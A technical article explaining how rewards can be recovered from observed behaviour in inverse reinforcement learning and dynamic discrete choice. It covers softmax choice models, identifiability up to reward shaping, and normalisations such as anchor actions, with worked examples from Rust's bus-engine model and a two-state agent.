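# Recovering rewards from behaviour when there are many or continuous actions: identifiability, normalisation and estimation

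## What does inverse reinforcement learning try to recover, and from what data?

Inverse reinforcement learning tries to work out an agent's reward from a record of what the agent did. The agent can be a driver, a doctor, a firm or a robot, and the reward is a number for each action in each situation that measures how much the agent gains by taking it. In ordinary reinforcement learning, a programmer specifies the reward and an algorithm looks for behaviour that collects as much of it as possible over time. Kalman raised a version of the inverse problem in control theory in 1964, and economists have estimated preferences from sequences of decisions since at least the 1980s, under the name dynamic discrete choice. Machine learning researchers took it up in 2000, when Ng and Russell published *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*. They wanted to teach machines skills from demonstrations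 and to find out which reward a natural system is optimising.

### States, actions and rewards

A convenient example comes from *Optimal Replacement of GMC Bus Engines* (Rust, 1987), one of the founding papers of dynamic discrete choice. It models the decisions of Harold Zurcher, superintendent of maintenance at the bus company in Madison, Wisconsin. According to Iskhakov's teaching notebook on the model, each bus came into the shop once a month. Zurcher then chose between ordinary maintenance and a replacement engine.

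The standard description of such a problem is a Markov decision process. It has a set of states s (here, the mileage on the engine) and a set of actions a (maintain or replace). A transition law P gives the probability of each next state s′ given the current state and action. "Markov" means that, given these, the probability does not depend on earlier history. The reward r(s,a) is what the agent gains immediately. Zurcher's rewards are costs, a small one each month he keeps an old engine and a large one when he replaces it. A discount factor γ, with 0 ≤ γ < 1, multiplies a reward by γ for each month of delay.

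A policy π(a|s) gives the probability of each action in each state, and the behaviour policy is the one that the observed agent follows. Two more functions keep track of the future. The value function V(s) is the expected discounted total that the agent can collect from state s onward. The Q-function is the same total when the agent takes action a first and acts optimally afterwards:

Q(s,a) = r(s,a) + γ E[V(s′) | s,a]

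In an invented example with γ = 0.9, a worn engine costs 1 to keep running this month and leaves a bus worth −10 on average, so Q(s, maintain) = −1 + 0.9 × (−10) = −10. A new engine costs 7.5 and leaves a bus worth −5, so Q(s, replace) = −7.5 + 0.9 × (−5) = −12. The Q-value of maintenance is higher by 2, even though replacement leaves a bus worth 5 more.

### What the analyst sees

The data are triples (s, a, s′), where s is the mileage, a is the decision, and s′ is the mileage a month later. The data don't include rewards. An invoice may give the price of an engine, but there is no record of how much a breakdown on the road bothers the superintendent.

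With enough triples, the analyst can estimate the policy and the transition probabilities by counting. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, give the simplest estimators. The share of visits to state s on which the agent took action a converges to π(a|s), and the share of those occasions that led to s′ converges to P(s′|s,a), provided that every state-action pair keeps recurring. Counting does not give the discount factor. Analysts often assume a value for it, as Rawat and Rust (2026) observe in their survey of the two fields, *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*.

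So the cleanest version of the problem grants the analyst π, P and γ exactly and asks for r.

### Why the choice model has randomness in it

An agent who maximises only expected discounted reward obeys the ordinary Bellman equation, in which V(s) is the largest of the Q(s,a). Unless actions tie, the agent always takes the same action in a given state, but in real records the action varies. If Zurcher replaced one engine at a given mileage and kept another at the same mileage, a model with a single best action in each state would assign that record probability zero, whatever the reward.

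The usual repair is the softmax choice model:

π(a|s) = exp(Q(s,a)/τ) / Σ_b exp(Q(s,b)/τ)

Every action has some probability of being chosen, and better actions have more. The lower the temperature τ, the more strongly the agent favours better actions. With the numbers above, the agent chooses maintenance with probability 0.88 and replacement with probability 0.12 when τ = 1. When τ = 2, these probabilities are 0.73 and 0.27. As τ falls to zero, the agent goes back to always taking the best action.

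This formula is convenient for curve fitting, and it also follows from either of two models of the agent. The models come from different fields but lead to the same equations.

### First account: an agent who gains from randomness

In maximum-entropy inverse reinforcement learning, the agent collects the reward plus a bonus for being unpredictable. The measure of unpredictability is entropy, H(q) = −Σ_a q(a) log q(a), which is zero when one action is certain and reaches its maximum when all are equally likely. Fix a state s and let the agent pick any probabilities q over the actions. The value of the state is then

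V(s) = max over q of { Σ_a q(a) Q(s,a) + τ H(q) }

The expression in braces is strictly concave in q, so setting its derivative to zero finds the maximum. With a multiplier η for the constraint that the probabilities add up to one, the condition for each action is

Q(s,a) − τ log q(a) − τ − η = 0

Everything except the first two terms is the same for all actions. Hence log q(a) equals Q(s,a)/τ plus a constant, and that is the softmax rule. Putting the rule back into the objective gives the value:

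V(s) = τ log Σ_a exp(Q(s,a)/τ)

The right-hand side is the log-sum-exp of the Q-values, a smooth approximation to their maximum. It is at least the largest Q-value and exceeds it by at most τ times the logarithm of the number of actions. In the bus example it is −9.87, while the largest Q-value is −10. Computing the objective directly gives the same result, since the average Q-value under the softmax policy is −10.24 and the entropy bonus adds 0.37.

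One substitution remains. Using this V in the definition of Q gives the soft Bellman equation:

Q(s,a) = r(s,a) + γ E[ τ log Σ_b exp(Q(s′,b)/τ) | s,a ]

For bounded rewards, the equation has exactly one bounded solution. Kang (2026), in *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL*, proves this by showing that the log-sum-exp changes by at most the largest change in its inputs. Applying the right-hand side to two candidate Q-functions therefore leaves the largest gap between them at most γ times what it was, and repeating the step brings them together. A given reward thus leads to one Q-function and one policy.

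Ziebart originally used entropy to choose among policies. His method selects the highest-entropy policy among those that reproduce the demonstrator's average discounted features (such as miles driven or engines bought). Gleave and Toyer (2022) work through the derivation in *A Primer on Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* and show that the multipliers on the matching constraints act as the weights of a reward function.

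The 2008 version of the method maximises the entropy of whole trajectories, meaning complete sequences of states and actions. When transitions involve chance, this entropy combines randomness in the environment with randomness in the agent's choices, which biases the modelled agent towards gambles. Gleave and Toyer give the example of a choice between a long, sure path to a goal and a shortcut that may end badly. The trajectory version in effect lets the agent make the shortcut more likely to turn out well, at a penalty. The 2010 correction uses causal entropy, which counts only the randomness of each action given what the agent knows at that moment. The two versions agree when transitions are deterministic.

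### Second account: an agent with reasons the analyst cannot see

Economists explain the same scatter without assuming that the agent likes randomness. In Rust's model, Zurcher always takes the action that is best for him, but he knows things the analyst does not, such as that a mechanic is off sick or that an engine sounds wrong. The model represents this private knowledge as a shock ε(a), drawn afresh every month and added to the reward of each action. Zurcher picks the action with the largest Q(s,a) + ε(a), so his choices look random to an observer who sees only the mileage.

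The shocks follow a Gumbel distribution, a bell-like curve with a longer tail on the right. With location m and scale τ, the probability that a Gumbel variable falls below x is exp(−exp(−(x − m)/τ)). The reason for choosing it shows up when one asks how good the best action is. The largest of several independent variables falls below x only if all of them do, so the probabilities multiply:

exp( −exp(−x/τ) · Σ_a exp(m_a/τ) )

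This is another Gumbel distribution with the same scale, and its location is τ log Σ_a exp(m_a/τ). If the shocks have mean zero, each location lies below the corresponding Q(s,a) by the same constant, and the constant cancels when one takes the mean of the maximum. The expected value of the best action is therefore τ log Σ_a exp(Q(s,a)/τ), the same log-sum-exp as before. A standard integral gives the probability that action a comes out on top, and the answer is the softmax formula. (Shocks with a non-zero mean move all values by one constant and leave the choices alone.)

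In the bus example, Zurcher's choices are deterministic given the shocks, but they look random to an analyst who can't see the shocks. He replaces the worn engine only in months when the shocks favour replacement enough. In those months the shock to replacement averages 2.13, which raises its average value from −12 to −9.87. When he maintains the engine, the shock to maintenance averages 0.13, which raises its average value from −10 to the same −9.87. In general, the shock to the chosen action a averages −τ log π(a|s), and averaging this over actions under π gives τ times the entropy. This entropy term can be read either as the agent's preference for entropy itself or as the average effect of private information that the analyst doesn't observe.

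Kang states as a theorem that if the scales match and the shocks have mean zero, the same reward and discount factor give the two agents the same Q-function, policy and distribution of triples. The agents therefore cannot be distinguished using any amount of such data.

The entropy bonus and the shock model still differ in meaning. Rawat and Rust doubt that people care about the entropy of their own policies, though they mention Matějka and McKay's defence that entropy can represent the cost of gathering information before a one-off choice. Gleave and Toyer treat the bonus mainly as a way to model suboptimal actions as random mistakes. If Zurcher replaces a fairly new engine, he may have made a mistake or had a good reason, and an economist measuring his welfare would count the two differently. Rawat and Rust also call the shock model's Gumbel form and the independence of its shocks over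 time restrictive, and say that computational convenience motivates both. A slow oil leak that Zurcher knows about but the analyst doesn't would violate independence because it would persist from month to month.

Under either account, with τ = 1, the logarithm of the policy is Q(s,a) − V(s), or written out:

log π(a|s) = r(s,a) + γ E[V(s′) | s,a] − V(s)

The analyst knows the left-hand side of the equation and wants to recover the reward, which is the first term on the right. Because V is also unknown, many rewards fit the same behaviour.

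### Why want the reward at all?

If the aim is only to reproduce what the agent does, the policy is enough, and learning it directly from pairs of states and actions (imitation learning, or behavioural cloning) is easier than recovering the reward. The main reason to recover the reward is that policies change when circumstances do. If the price of engines doubles, Zurcher's old replacement rates are a poor guide to his new ones, but an analyst who knows Zurcher's reward can change the price in it and solve for the new policy. Cao and colleagues trace this point to the economist Robert Lucas, who argued in 1976 that people's decision rules change whenever their environment changes.

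Rawat and Rust give the example of car taxes in Denmark, which has long taxed new cars at one of the highest rates in the world. The rate has varied so little that past data could hardly show what a cut would do. Gillingham and colleagues therefore estimated consumers' preferences under the existing tax and then simulated alternatives. They found that lowering the tax on new cars and raising the tax on petrol could leave most citizens better off, raise total tax revenue from cars and reduce carbon dioxide emissions. The largest published application of inverse reinforcement learning that Rawat and Rust know of is in Google Maps, where a reward model with 360 million parameters, fitted to 110 million trips, improved the quality of recommended routes by 16 to 24 percent.

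Another reason to recover the reward is to interpret behaviour. A doctor's treatment decisions depend on both the immediate burden on the patient and how the doctor expects the disease to progress, and the policy alone doesn't separate the two. The reward isolates how the doctor trades off risk against benefit, which a health economist would want to know.

Comparing agents requires the same separation. Two superintendents may replace engines at different rates because one dislikes breakdowns more, or because one runs buses in a hilly city where engines wear out sooner. An analyst can't distinguish these explanations from the policies alone, but may be able to by comparing the two rewards under the same convention.

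### Larger action sets, and notation

Zurcher chooses between two actions. With hundreds of actions, each one appears rarely in the data, and when actions are continuous (a steering angle or a drug dose), almost all of them never appear. The sum over actions in the soft Bellman equation also takes more computation as the number of actions grows, and it becomes an integral when actions are continuous.

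Choices identify only the ratio r/τ, because doubling both the reward r and the temperature τ leaves every choice probability unchanged. So τ is set to 1 below unless it appears in a formula. The notation follows *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* (2025). Other sources use several of the same letters for different things.

| Letter | Meaning | In other sources |
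|---|---|---|
| r(s,a) | reward | f in Cao and colleagues |
| π | behaviour policy: probabilities of actions, or a density when actions are continuous | |
| u(s,a) | log-policy, the logarithm of π | |
| γ | discount factor | β in Rawat and Rust and in Kang |
| τ | temperature: the weight on entropy, or the scale of the shocks | σ in Rawat and Rust; λ in Cao and colleagues and in Kang, where τ is a trajectory |
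| c(s) | shaping function: a function of the state that changes the reward without changing behaviour | h, with the opposite sign, in Rawat and Rust |
| μ | reference distribution: weights over actions for averaging the reward in a state | in Gleave and Toyer, μ is a set of multipliers |
| g(s) | target: the value at which an analyst fixes that average | in Gleave and Toyer, g is the dual function |
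| λ | reference measure: the measure of volume on a continuous action set | see τ |

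## Why does behaviour leave the reward undetermined?

Behaviour shows how an agent's Q-values compare, but not how much of each is immediate reward and how much is future value. A driver who keeps to the motorway may enjoy driving on it, or may only want to reach the town at its end. Cao and colleagues worked out exactly which rewards are consistent with the behaviour of an agent that follows the softmax choice model.

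### The compatible rewards

Suppose that every action has positive probability in every state and that the analyst knows π, P, γ and τ. Then the compatible rewards are exactly the functions

r(s,a) = τ log π(a|s) + c(s) − γ E[c(s′) | s,a]

with one reward for each function c of the state. The function c is also the value function of an agent who has that reward.

Every compatible reward has this form. In the softmax model, τ log π(a|s) equals r(s,a) + γ E[V(s′) | s,a] − V(s). Solving for r(s,a) gives the formula with c = V.

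We still have to show that every bounded c gives a reward that produces the policy π. For any such c, we define r by the formula and try Q(s,a) = τ log π(a|s) + c(s) as the agent's Q-function.

1. Dividing this Q by τ and exponentiating gives π(a|s) exp(c(s)/τ). The probabilities add up to one, so the sum over actions is exp(c(s)/τ), and the log-sum-exp of Q in state s is simply c(s).
2. The right-hand side of the soft Bellman equation is therefore r(s,a) + γ E[c(s′) | s,a]. Once the formula for r goes in, the two terms with γ cancel and leave τ log π(a|s) + c(s), which is Q again. The equation has only one bounded solution, so this must be the agent's Q-function.
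3. The softmax policy for this Q is π(a|s) exp(c(s)/τ) divided by exp(c(s)/τ), which is π(a|s).

Different functions c give different rewards, because each reward has only one value function. This argument is similar to one in Kang's lecture note. Cao and colleagues give a longer proof. They consider the states where the true value function is furthest above and furthest below c, and show that, because of discounting, both gaps must be zero.

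The proof does not depend on where π came from, so even an agent who rolled dice or followed a bad habit would have compatible rewards. A perfect fit to the observed policy is therefore no evidence that the softmax model is right, at least when the analyst puts no restrictions on the reward. As *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* points out, the calculation still gives a well-defined reward when the model is wrong, but it need not be the agent's actual reward.

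### The log-policy is itself a compatible reward

Setting c to zero everywhere gives r = τ log π, so an analyst who has copied the agent's policy can compute a reward that explains it without solving any equation.

This reward's average in each state is minus τ times the entropy of the policy there. The entropy bonus cancels this exactly, so every state has value zero. The agent can therefore ignore where it goes next and treat each decision as if it were the last. The formula also doesn't contain the discount factor or the transition law, so the same reward produces the same policy whatever they are.

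The economist Charles Manski similarly argued in 1993 that a model in which people plan ahead is observationally equivalent to one in which their discount factor is zero. The discount factor γ therefore can't be identified from behaviour when the reward is unrestricted, because some reward fits the behaviour perfectly whatever γ the analyst assumes.

Some software estimates the reward by searching for the one under which the observed actions are most likely. This search has no unique answer, because all compatible rewards give those actions the same likelihood. Methods that report a single reward rely on a further restriction, which is often implicit.

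### An example with two states

Suppose an agent can be in one of two states, x or y, and has two actions. "Stay" always keeps it in its current state, and "move" always takes it to the other. Let γ = 0.5 and τ = 1. The agent stays with probability 0.8 in x and 0.5 in y.

The table gives three compatible rewards. The middle one comes from c(x) = 1 and c(y) = 0. For example, the formula gives staying in x a reward of −0.223 + 1 − 0.5 × 1 = 0.277.

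| State and action | Probability | log π (c = 0) | c(x) = 1, c(y) = 0 | c(x) = 4, c(y) = 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| x, stay | 0.8 | −0.223 | 0.277 | 1.777 |
| x, move | 0.2 | −1.609 | −0.609 | 2.391 |
| y, stay | 0.5 | −0.693 | −0.693 | −0.693 |
| y, move | 0.5 | −0.693 | −1.193 | −2.693 |

If the reward is log π, both states have value zero, so the Q-values equal the rewards. Exponentiating the Q-values gives the observed probabilities.

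For c(x) = 1 and c(y) = 0, the values of the states should be 1 and 0. In x, the Q-value of staying is 0.277 + 0.5 × 1 = 0.777, and that of moving is −0.609 + 0.5 × 0 = −0.609. Their exponentials are 2.175 and 0.544, which sum to 2.718. The logarithm of that sum is 1, the expected value of x, and the agent stays with probability 0.8 and moves with probability 0.2. In y, the Q-value of staying is −0.693, and that of moving is −1.193 + 0.5 × 1 = −0.693. Each exponential is 0.5, so the value of y is 0. The agent picks each action half the time in y, so its policy in both states is the same as before.

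The two rewards nevertheless explain the agent's behaviour differently. Under log π, an agent in y gets the same immediate reward from staying and from moving. Under the middle reward, it gets 0.5 less from moving than from staying, but accepts this because x is a better state to be in.

In the last column, moving out of x brings a higher immediate reward than staying. The agent still stays four times out of five because x is worth 4 more than y. So even the order of two rewards in the same state can depend on the choice of c.

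### Why the difference never shows

Any two compatible rewards differ by a term of the form c(s) − γ E[c(s′) | s,a]. An agent that collects this term at every step of a path receives c at the current state and loses γ times c at the next one. A step later it receives c at that next state, discounted by γ, which cancels the loss. Only c at the starting state remains, so every plan from that state gains the same amount and the term doesn't change which plan is best. In the example with c(x) = 1, an agent that starts in x and stays forever collects an extra 0.5 at each step, for a discounted total of 1. An agent that moves to y at once and stays there collects an extra 1 immediately and nothing afterwards.

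Reinforcement learning researchers knew this cancellation from the forward problem. Programmers often add extra rewards to guide a learning agent, and poorly chosen ones backfire. An agent rewarded for each step towards a goal, with no penalty for steps away, may collect the most reward by going in circles. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, showed that an extra reward leaves the best policy unchanged if it is the difference in some potential function between the two states of a transition. They called the technique reward shaping, which is why c is called a shaping function. They also proved that any other addition may change the best policy unless one assumes more about the environment.

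That result and the theorem of Cao and colleagues concern slightly different questions. Ng and colleagues wanted additions to the reward that never change the behaviour of an agent that always takes the best action, whatever the environment. In a single environment, many other rewards are usually compatible with such an agent's behaviour, because it doesn't show how much better the best action is than the others. Under the softmax model, the action probabilities determine the size of each advantage, so shaping is the only freedom left in a known environment.

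### One free number per state

A count of unknowns gives the same answer. With |S| states and |A| actions, the reward consists of |S||A| numbers. The policy supplies |A| − 1 independent numbers in each state, because the probabilities there must add up to one. The difference is

|S||A| − |S|(|A| − 1) = |S|

which is one free number per state, however many actions there are. In the example there are four unknown rewards and two independent probabilities, and the two free numbers are c(x) and c(y).

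With 100 states and two actions, behaviour supplies 100 of the 200 numbers that the analyst needs. With 1,000 actions, it supplies 99,900 of 100,000. Even so, behaviour does not determine any individual reward in either case, because adding a constant k to c adds (1 − γ)k to every reward.

Economists had reached much the same conclusion earlier. John Rust showed in 1994 that dynamic discrete choice models are in general not identified, meaning that different preferences can produce the same data. *Identifying Dynamic Discrete Decision Processes* (Magnac and Thesmar, 2002) shows what must be assumed to identify the rewards in a model with two periods and any continuous distribution of shocks. The analyst has to fix the shock distribution, the discount factor and, for one reference action in every state, both the current reward and the next-period value. For each set of these assumptions, exactly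 one set of remaining rewards fits the observed choices, so the choices cannot be used to decide between the assumptions.

Behaviour still determines some comparisons. The difference between two Q-values in the same state is always τ log(π(a|s)/π(b|s)), because c(s) cancels. If the two actions also lead to the same distribution of next states, the terms with γ cancel too, so behaviour determines the difference between their immediate rewards. Magnac and Thesmar identify another such quantity, given the discount factor and the shock distribution. It is the value of taking some action now and the reference action next period, minus the value of taking the reference action in both periods, with the best choices thereafter in each case. In the two-state example, with "stay" as the reference, moving to y and then staying a step is worth 1.621 less than staying in x for two steps in all three columns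 of the table.

The count also relies on the assumption that the reward depends only on the state and the action. Cao and colleagues remark that letting it depend on the next state too adds no generality in a fixed environment, since the agent responds only to its average over next states. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, keep the dependence and argue that it reveals structure that the simpler treatment misses. As a hypothetical example, a breakdown that costs 10 and happens with probability 0.1 affects a superintendent's choices in the same way as a certain cost of 1. An analyst who wants to predict what happens when breakdowns become more common needs to know which of these costs the superintendent faces.

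### The scale comes from outside

Behaviour determines only the ratio r/τ, so the rewards in the table also depend on the assumption that τ = 1. Assuming τ = 2 would double every reward.

Cao and colleagues treat τ as given. In the economic version, τ is part of the shock distribution, which the analyst has to assume anyway. The common normalisation of setting one action's reward to zero doesn't fix the scale, because that reward stays at zero when all rewards are multiplied by a constant.

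A known price difference could determine τ. Suppose two suppliers sell Zurcher identical engines, one charges $100 more, and he buys from the cheaper supplier three times as often. The two actions have the same consequences for the bus, so their rewards differ by τ log 3. If only the price separates them, τ is 100/log 3, or about $91, and the analyst can express the other rewards in dollars too. But the analyst has to know the price difference and assume how price enters the reward, and neither comes from the record of choices.

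### Beyond finite sets

Cao and colleagues prove their theorem for finitely many states and actions. They expect essentially the same proof to work in continuous settings, with some technical care. The three steps above do work there if log π is bounded and an integral replaces the sum.

Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour (2026) prove in *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that two rewards produce the same distribution of trajectories exactly when they differ by a shaping term plus a function that is zero, with probability one, at every state and action along the agent's path. Their result covers Borel spaces, a broad class that includes finite sets, intervals and regions of ordinary space. In their setting, the agent acts for a fixed number of steps without discounting, rewards are bounded and may change from step to step, and the action set has finite total volume, as a limited range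 of steering angles does.

This second function hardly arises in the finite case. A softmax agent gives positive density to every action, so the function can be nonzero only in states the agent never reaches and on sets of actions with zero volume. Suppose a driver gets a bonus of a million for a steering angle of exactly 10 degrees. The probability of hitting that angle is zero, and a single point contributes nothing to the integral over actions, so the bonus changes neither the driver's behaviour nor the value of any state. By contrast, a bonus for all angles between 10 and 10.1 degrees would change the observed behaviour.

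If an analyst knew the softmax density at every point, the reward would again be determined up to shaping. But no amount of data can distinguish two densities that differ only at one angle, so to infer anything about the reward at exactly 10 degrees, the analyst has to assume it is close to the reward at neighbouring angles.

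## Which conditions single out one reward?

Behaviour leaves one number per state open, so an analyst who wants a single reward has to add one condition per state. Fixing an average of the rewards there is enough. The analyst chooses weights μ(a|s) over the actions in each state, none of them negative and adding up to one, together with a bounded target g(s), and requires

Σ_a μ(a|s) r(s,a) = g(s) in every state s.

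*Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* introduces this condition as statewise affine normalisation. The weights have the form of a policy, and it helps to imagine someone following it, though it need not resemble the agent's behaviour.

### Why exactly one reward satisfies the condition

Every compatible reward has the form u(s,a) + c(s) − γ E[c(s′) | s,a], where u is the log-policy. Averaging this with the weights μ and setting the result equal to g gives an equation for c:

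c − γP_μ c = g − μu

Here μu is the weighted average of the log-policy in each state, and P_μ c is the expected value of c in the next state when μ picks the action. The right-hand side, which we call b, contains only known quantities.

Writing the equation as c = b + γP_μ c and substituting it into itself again and again produces a series:

c = b + γP_μ b + γ²P_μ² b + …

The term with γ^j is the expected value of b after j steps under μ, multiplied by γ^j. Its absolute value is at most γ^j times the largest absolute value of b, so the series converges by comparison with a geometric series. Its sum solves the equation.

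This is the only bounded solution. The difference d between any two bounded solutions satisfies d = γP_μ d, so the largest absolute value of d is at most γ times itself. Since γ is below one, d is zero everywhere.

The series also shows that c is the discounted total that somebody following μ would collect if the reward were g − u. The analyst can therefore compute c by evaluating a fixed policy, without searching over rewards.

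Because the argument works for any μ and g, exactly one compatible reward satisfies each normalisation, and no behavioural data can rule out any of these normalisations. Kang calls the anchor-action version a normalisation and not a restriction because the model can still represent any preferences. This is right for fitting behaviour, but an analyst who wants the agent's actual reward needs the condition to be true of the agent, and needs evidence for it other than the agent's choices.

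### Anchor actions

The most common normalisation puts all the weight on one action, the anchor, and usually sets its reward to zero. The equation becomes

c(s) = −log π(anchor|s) + γ E[c(s′) | s, anchor]

The first term is larger when the agent takes the anchor less often. An agent that keeps passing up an option worth zero must have a better one, so its state must be valuable.

In the two-state example, let "move" be the anchor. The agent moves with probability 0.2 in x and 0.5 in y, and γ = 0.5, so

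c(x) = 1.609 + 0.5 c(y)
c(y) = 0.693 + 0.5 c(x)

The solution is c(x) = 2.608 and c(y) = 1.997. The reward for staying is then −0.223 + 0.5 × 2.608 = 1.081 in x and −0.693 + 0.5 × 1.997 = 0.305 in y.

Magnac and Thesmar needed to know both the current reward of their reference action and its value in the next period. Here it is enough to assume that the anchor's reward is known in every period, because the recursion then gives its next-period value.

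Economists often choose an outside option as the anchor, such as buying nothing or staying out of a market. *Efficient Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning and Dynamic Discrete Choice Models* (van der Laan, Bibaut and Kallus, 2026) mentions this as a case where domain knowledge may justify a reward of zero. In a one-off choice (γ = 0), setting that reward to zero is harmless, because the shaping function adds the same amount to every action in a state without affecting how they compare.

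With γ above zero, the same convention amounts to assuming that doing nothing is equally rewarding in every state. A shopper who buys no food is fine if the cupboard is full but goes hungry if it is empty. If the analyst sets the reward for not buying to zero in both states, the hunger has to be represented as a higher reward for buying food or for keeping a stock of it.

### What Rust actually assumed

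Rust's bus-engine model is the standard example of an anchor, but it isn't literally a zero anchor. In Rust's specification, keeping an engine costs an operating cost that depends on its mileage. Replacing it costs a fixed amount RC plus the operating cost of a new engine, which Rust sets to zero. The reward for replacement is therefore −RC at every mileage. Kang writes that this payoff is part of the specification and not something to estimate, but Rust did estimate it. For 104 buses, with a straight-line cost curve and a monthly discount factor of 0.9999, the estimate of RC was 9.76 in units of the shock scale. (Zurcher also gave Rust cost data for 1985, which put the average replacement at $8,062 in labour and parts and allow a conversion into dollars.)

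Adding RC to every reward turns this into a zero anchor on "replace". It is shaping by a constant and changes no choices.

Choices leave one free number in every state, but they can still reveal RC because Rust assumes that replacement costs the same at every mileage. He divides mileage into 90 intervals, so this assumption supplies 89 equalities, and the zero operating cost of a new engine is the ninetieth condition. An engine with no miles on it has the same future whether Zurcher keeps it or replaces it with another new one. The two actions then differ only by RC, so RC equals the logarithm of the odds of keeping the engine.

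At the estimated value, those odds are about 17,000 to 1. Rust had only 8,156 monthly observations, so he could not have measured them by counting. The figure depends on both the constant replacement cost and the shape he assumed for the cost curve.

The cost of replacement might also vary with mileage. RC is the price of a new engine minus the scrap value of the old one. If a worn-out engine fetches less as scrap, replacement costs more at high mileage, and a constant RC leaves out this difference.

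Errors of this kind spread. Suppose that in the two-state example moving really costs 1 in x and nothing in y, but the analyst sets both to zero. The error in c solves the same equation as before, with the error in g on the right-hand side:

e(x) = 1 + 0.5 e(y)
e(y) = 0 + 0.5 e(x)

This gives e(x) = 1.333 and e(y) = 0.667. The analyst overstates the reward of staying by 0.667 in x and by 0.333 in y, even though the anchor in y was right. In general, the error in any reward can be as large as (1 + γ)/(1 − γ) times the largest error in g, or 19 times when γ = 0.9. An error in g that is the same in every state only shifts all rewards by that amount.

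### Anchors that vary with the state

If no single action has a known reward in every state, the analyst can use a different anchor a†(s) in each state. The same proof applies because μ may depend on the state. Typical choices are the status quo or the standard treatment for each stage of a disease.

Letting the anchor action differ by state makes an anchor easier to find, but it also makes setting every anchor's reward to zero harder to defend. For a patient with early kidney disease the anchor might be "no treatment", and for one with kidney failure "continue dialysis". Setting both to zero means assuming that a month of no treatment for the first patient is as good as a month of dialysis for the second. An analyst who has reason to think otherwise can put different values into g(s), but needs a source for them.

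### Averages, known values and outcome data

If no action stands out, the analyst can weight all actions equally and set their average reward in each state to zero. This requires no knowledge about any particular action, but it assumes that every state has the same average immediate reward. A state of severe illness in which every treatment hurts would then get the same average as good health.

The result also depends on how the analyst lists the actions. Replacement gets a weight of one half if Zurcher's options are "maintain" and "replace", but two thirds if the list splits "replace" into two actions, one for each of two engine suppliers.

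Another possibility is to use a known value function. Suppose a hospital once treated everyone by a fixed protocol μ and followed the patients for years. The analyst may then know h(s), the discounted total reward of following the protocol from state s onward, leaving out any entropy bonus. The Bellman equation for the protocol is h = μr + γP_μ h, so knowing h amounts to a statewise normalisation with

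g = h − γP_μ h

The target g can also come from a separate sample of outcomes. Take μ = π, so that the weights are the agent's own choice probabilities. Suppose the second sample records states and outcomes Y but not actions, that the people in it followed the same policy π, and that Y equals r(s,a) on average. Then the mean outcome in each state is

E[Y | s] = Σ_a π(a|s) r(s,a) = g(s)

and a regression of outcomes on states estimates g. Neither sample would be enough alone, because one lacks rewards and the other lacks actions. van der Laan and colleagues allow other weights as well, provided that the actions behind the outcomes follow those weights.

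I'd expect outcome data to be the most convincing of these options where they exist, since g is then a measurement.

Y must still measure what the decision-maker cares about. A doctor may care about costs and working hours as well as the patient's health. If Y records only health, the recovered reward will match health on average in every state, and neither sample will reveal the mismatch with the doctor's actual reward.

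A nonzero target must also be in the right units. Choices identify only r/τ, so the analyst can use a target in dollars or years of life only if they know the temperature τ. They can't infer τ from the outcomes, because for every τ some compatible reward has the required averages. A target of zero doesn't require knowing τ, because zero is the same in all units.

### One policy, several rewards

The table applies four normalisations to the two-state example. All four rewards produce exactly the same behaviour.

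| Condition in both states | x, stay | x, move | y, stay | y, move |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "move" earns 0 | 1.081 | 0 | 0.305 | 0 |
| "stay" earns 0 | 0 | −1.856 | 0 | 0.470 |
| average 0, equal weights | 0.637 | −0.637 | 0.056 | −0.056 |
| average 0, weights π | 0.300 | −1.200 | −0.057 | 0.057 |

In x, staying has the higher immediate reward in every row. In y, staying has the higher reward only under the normalisations that set either the reward for "move" or the equally weighted average reward to zero. Moving has the higher reward in the other two rows.

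The agent chooses each action half the time in y, so their Q-values there are equal. Any difference in immediate reward must offset a difference in what comes next:

r(y, stay) − r(y, move) = γ(c(x) − c(y))

With "move" as the anchor, c(x) = 2.608 and c(y) = 1.997. State x is better, so staying in y must give a higher immediate reward to make up for not being in x. With "stay" as the anchor, c(x) = 0.446 and c(y) = 1.386, and the order reverses.

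The last two rows use the same weights in y, one half on each action, because the agent chooses each action half the time there. Their weights differ only in x, but this changes which action earns more in y. So an analyst can't justify a normalisation by looking only at the state of interest.

If moving uses fuel and the analyst is sure that it never earns more than staying, this rules out the second and fourth rows. The first and third remain possible, along with many other rewards, so an inequality of this kind narrows the set without identifying a single reward.

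### Other linear conditions

A condition need not treat each state separately. Let A be any bounded linear rule that turns a reward function into a list of numbers, and require Ar = g. Substituting the formula for compatible rewards gives

A(c − γPc) = g − Au

where Pc stands for E[c(s′) | s,a]. As an appendix to *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* shows, this selects one reward if two things hold. Some bounded c must solve the equation, and no nonzero bounded c may make A(c − γPc) equal to zero. With finitely many states and one condition per state, both hold exactly when the matrix that takes c to A(c − γPc) is invertible. Rust's 90 conditions pass this test, although most of them compare rewards in different states.

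Plenty of reasonable-looking conditions fail it:

- Fixing the reward of a single action in a single state leaves the other states free.
- Fixing the difference between two actions with identical consequences, such as buying the same engine from either of two suppliers, adds nothing. Behaviour already determines that difference, so the condition is either redundant or false.
- Requiring both actions to earn the same in each state has no solution in the two-state example. The choices in x would need c(x) − c(y) = 2.773, and those in y would need c(x) = c(y).

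Fixing the statewise averages always singles out one reward because the weights are nonnegative and add up to one. Each equation then contains c(s) in full, while the future term can cancel at most a fraction γ of the largest absolute value of c. With negative weights, more than one reward can fit. In the example, if the weights are 1.5 on staying and −0.5 on moving, setting c(x) = 1 and c(y) = −1 changes the rewards without changing either weighted average.

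### The smallest compatible reward

The normalisations so far rest on something the analyst believes or has measured. Belomestny, Naumov and colleagues (2025), in *Statistical analysis of Inverse Entropy-regularized Reinforcement Learning*, use a mathematical criterion instead. Among all compatible rewards, they take the one with the smallest mean square,

minimise over c: E[ (τ log π(a|s) + c(s) − γ E[c(s′) | s,a])² ]

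where the outer average runs over the states and actions that the agent visits in the long run. They present the result as a canonical representative of the compatible rewards and do not claim that it is the agent's own.

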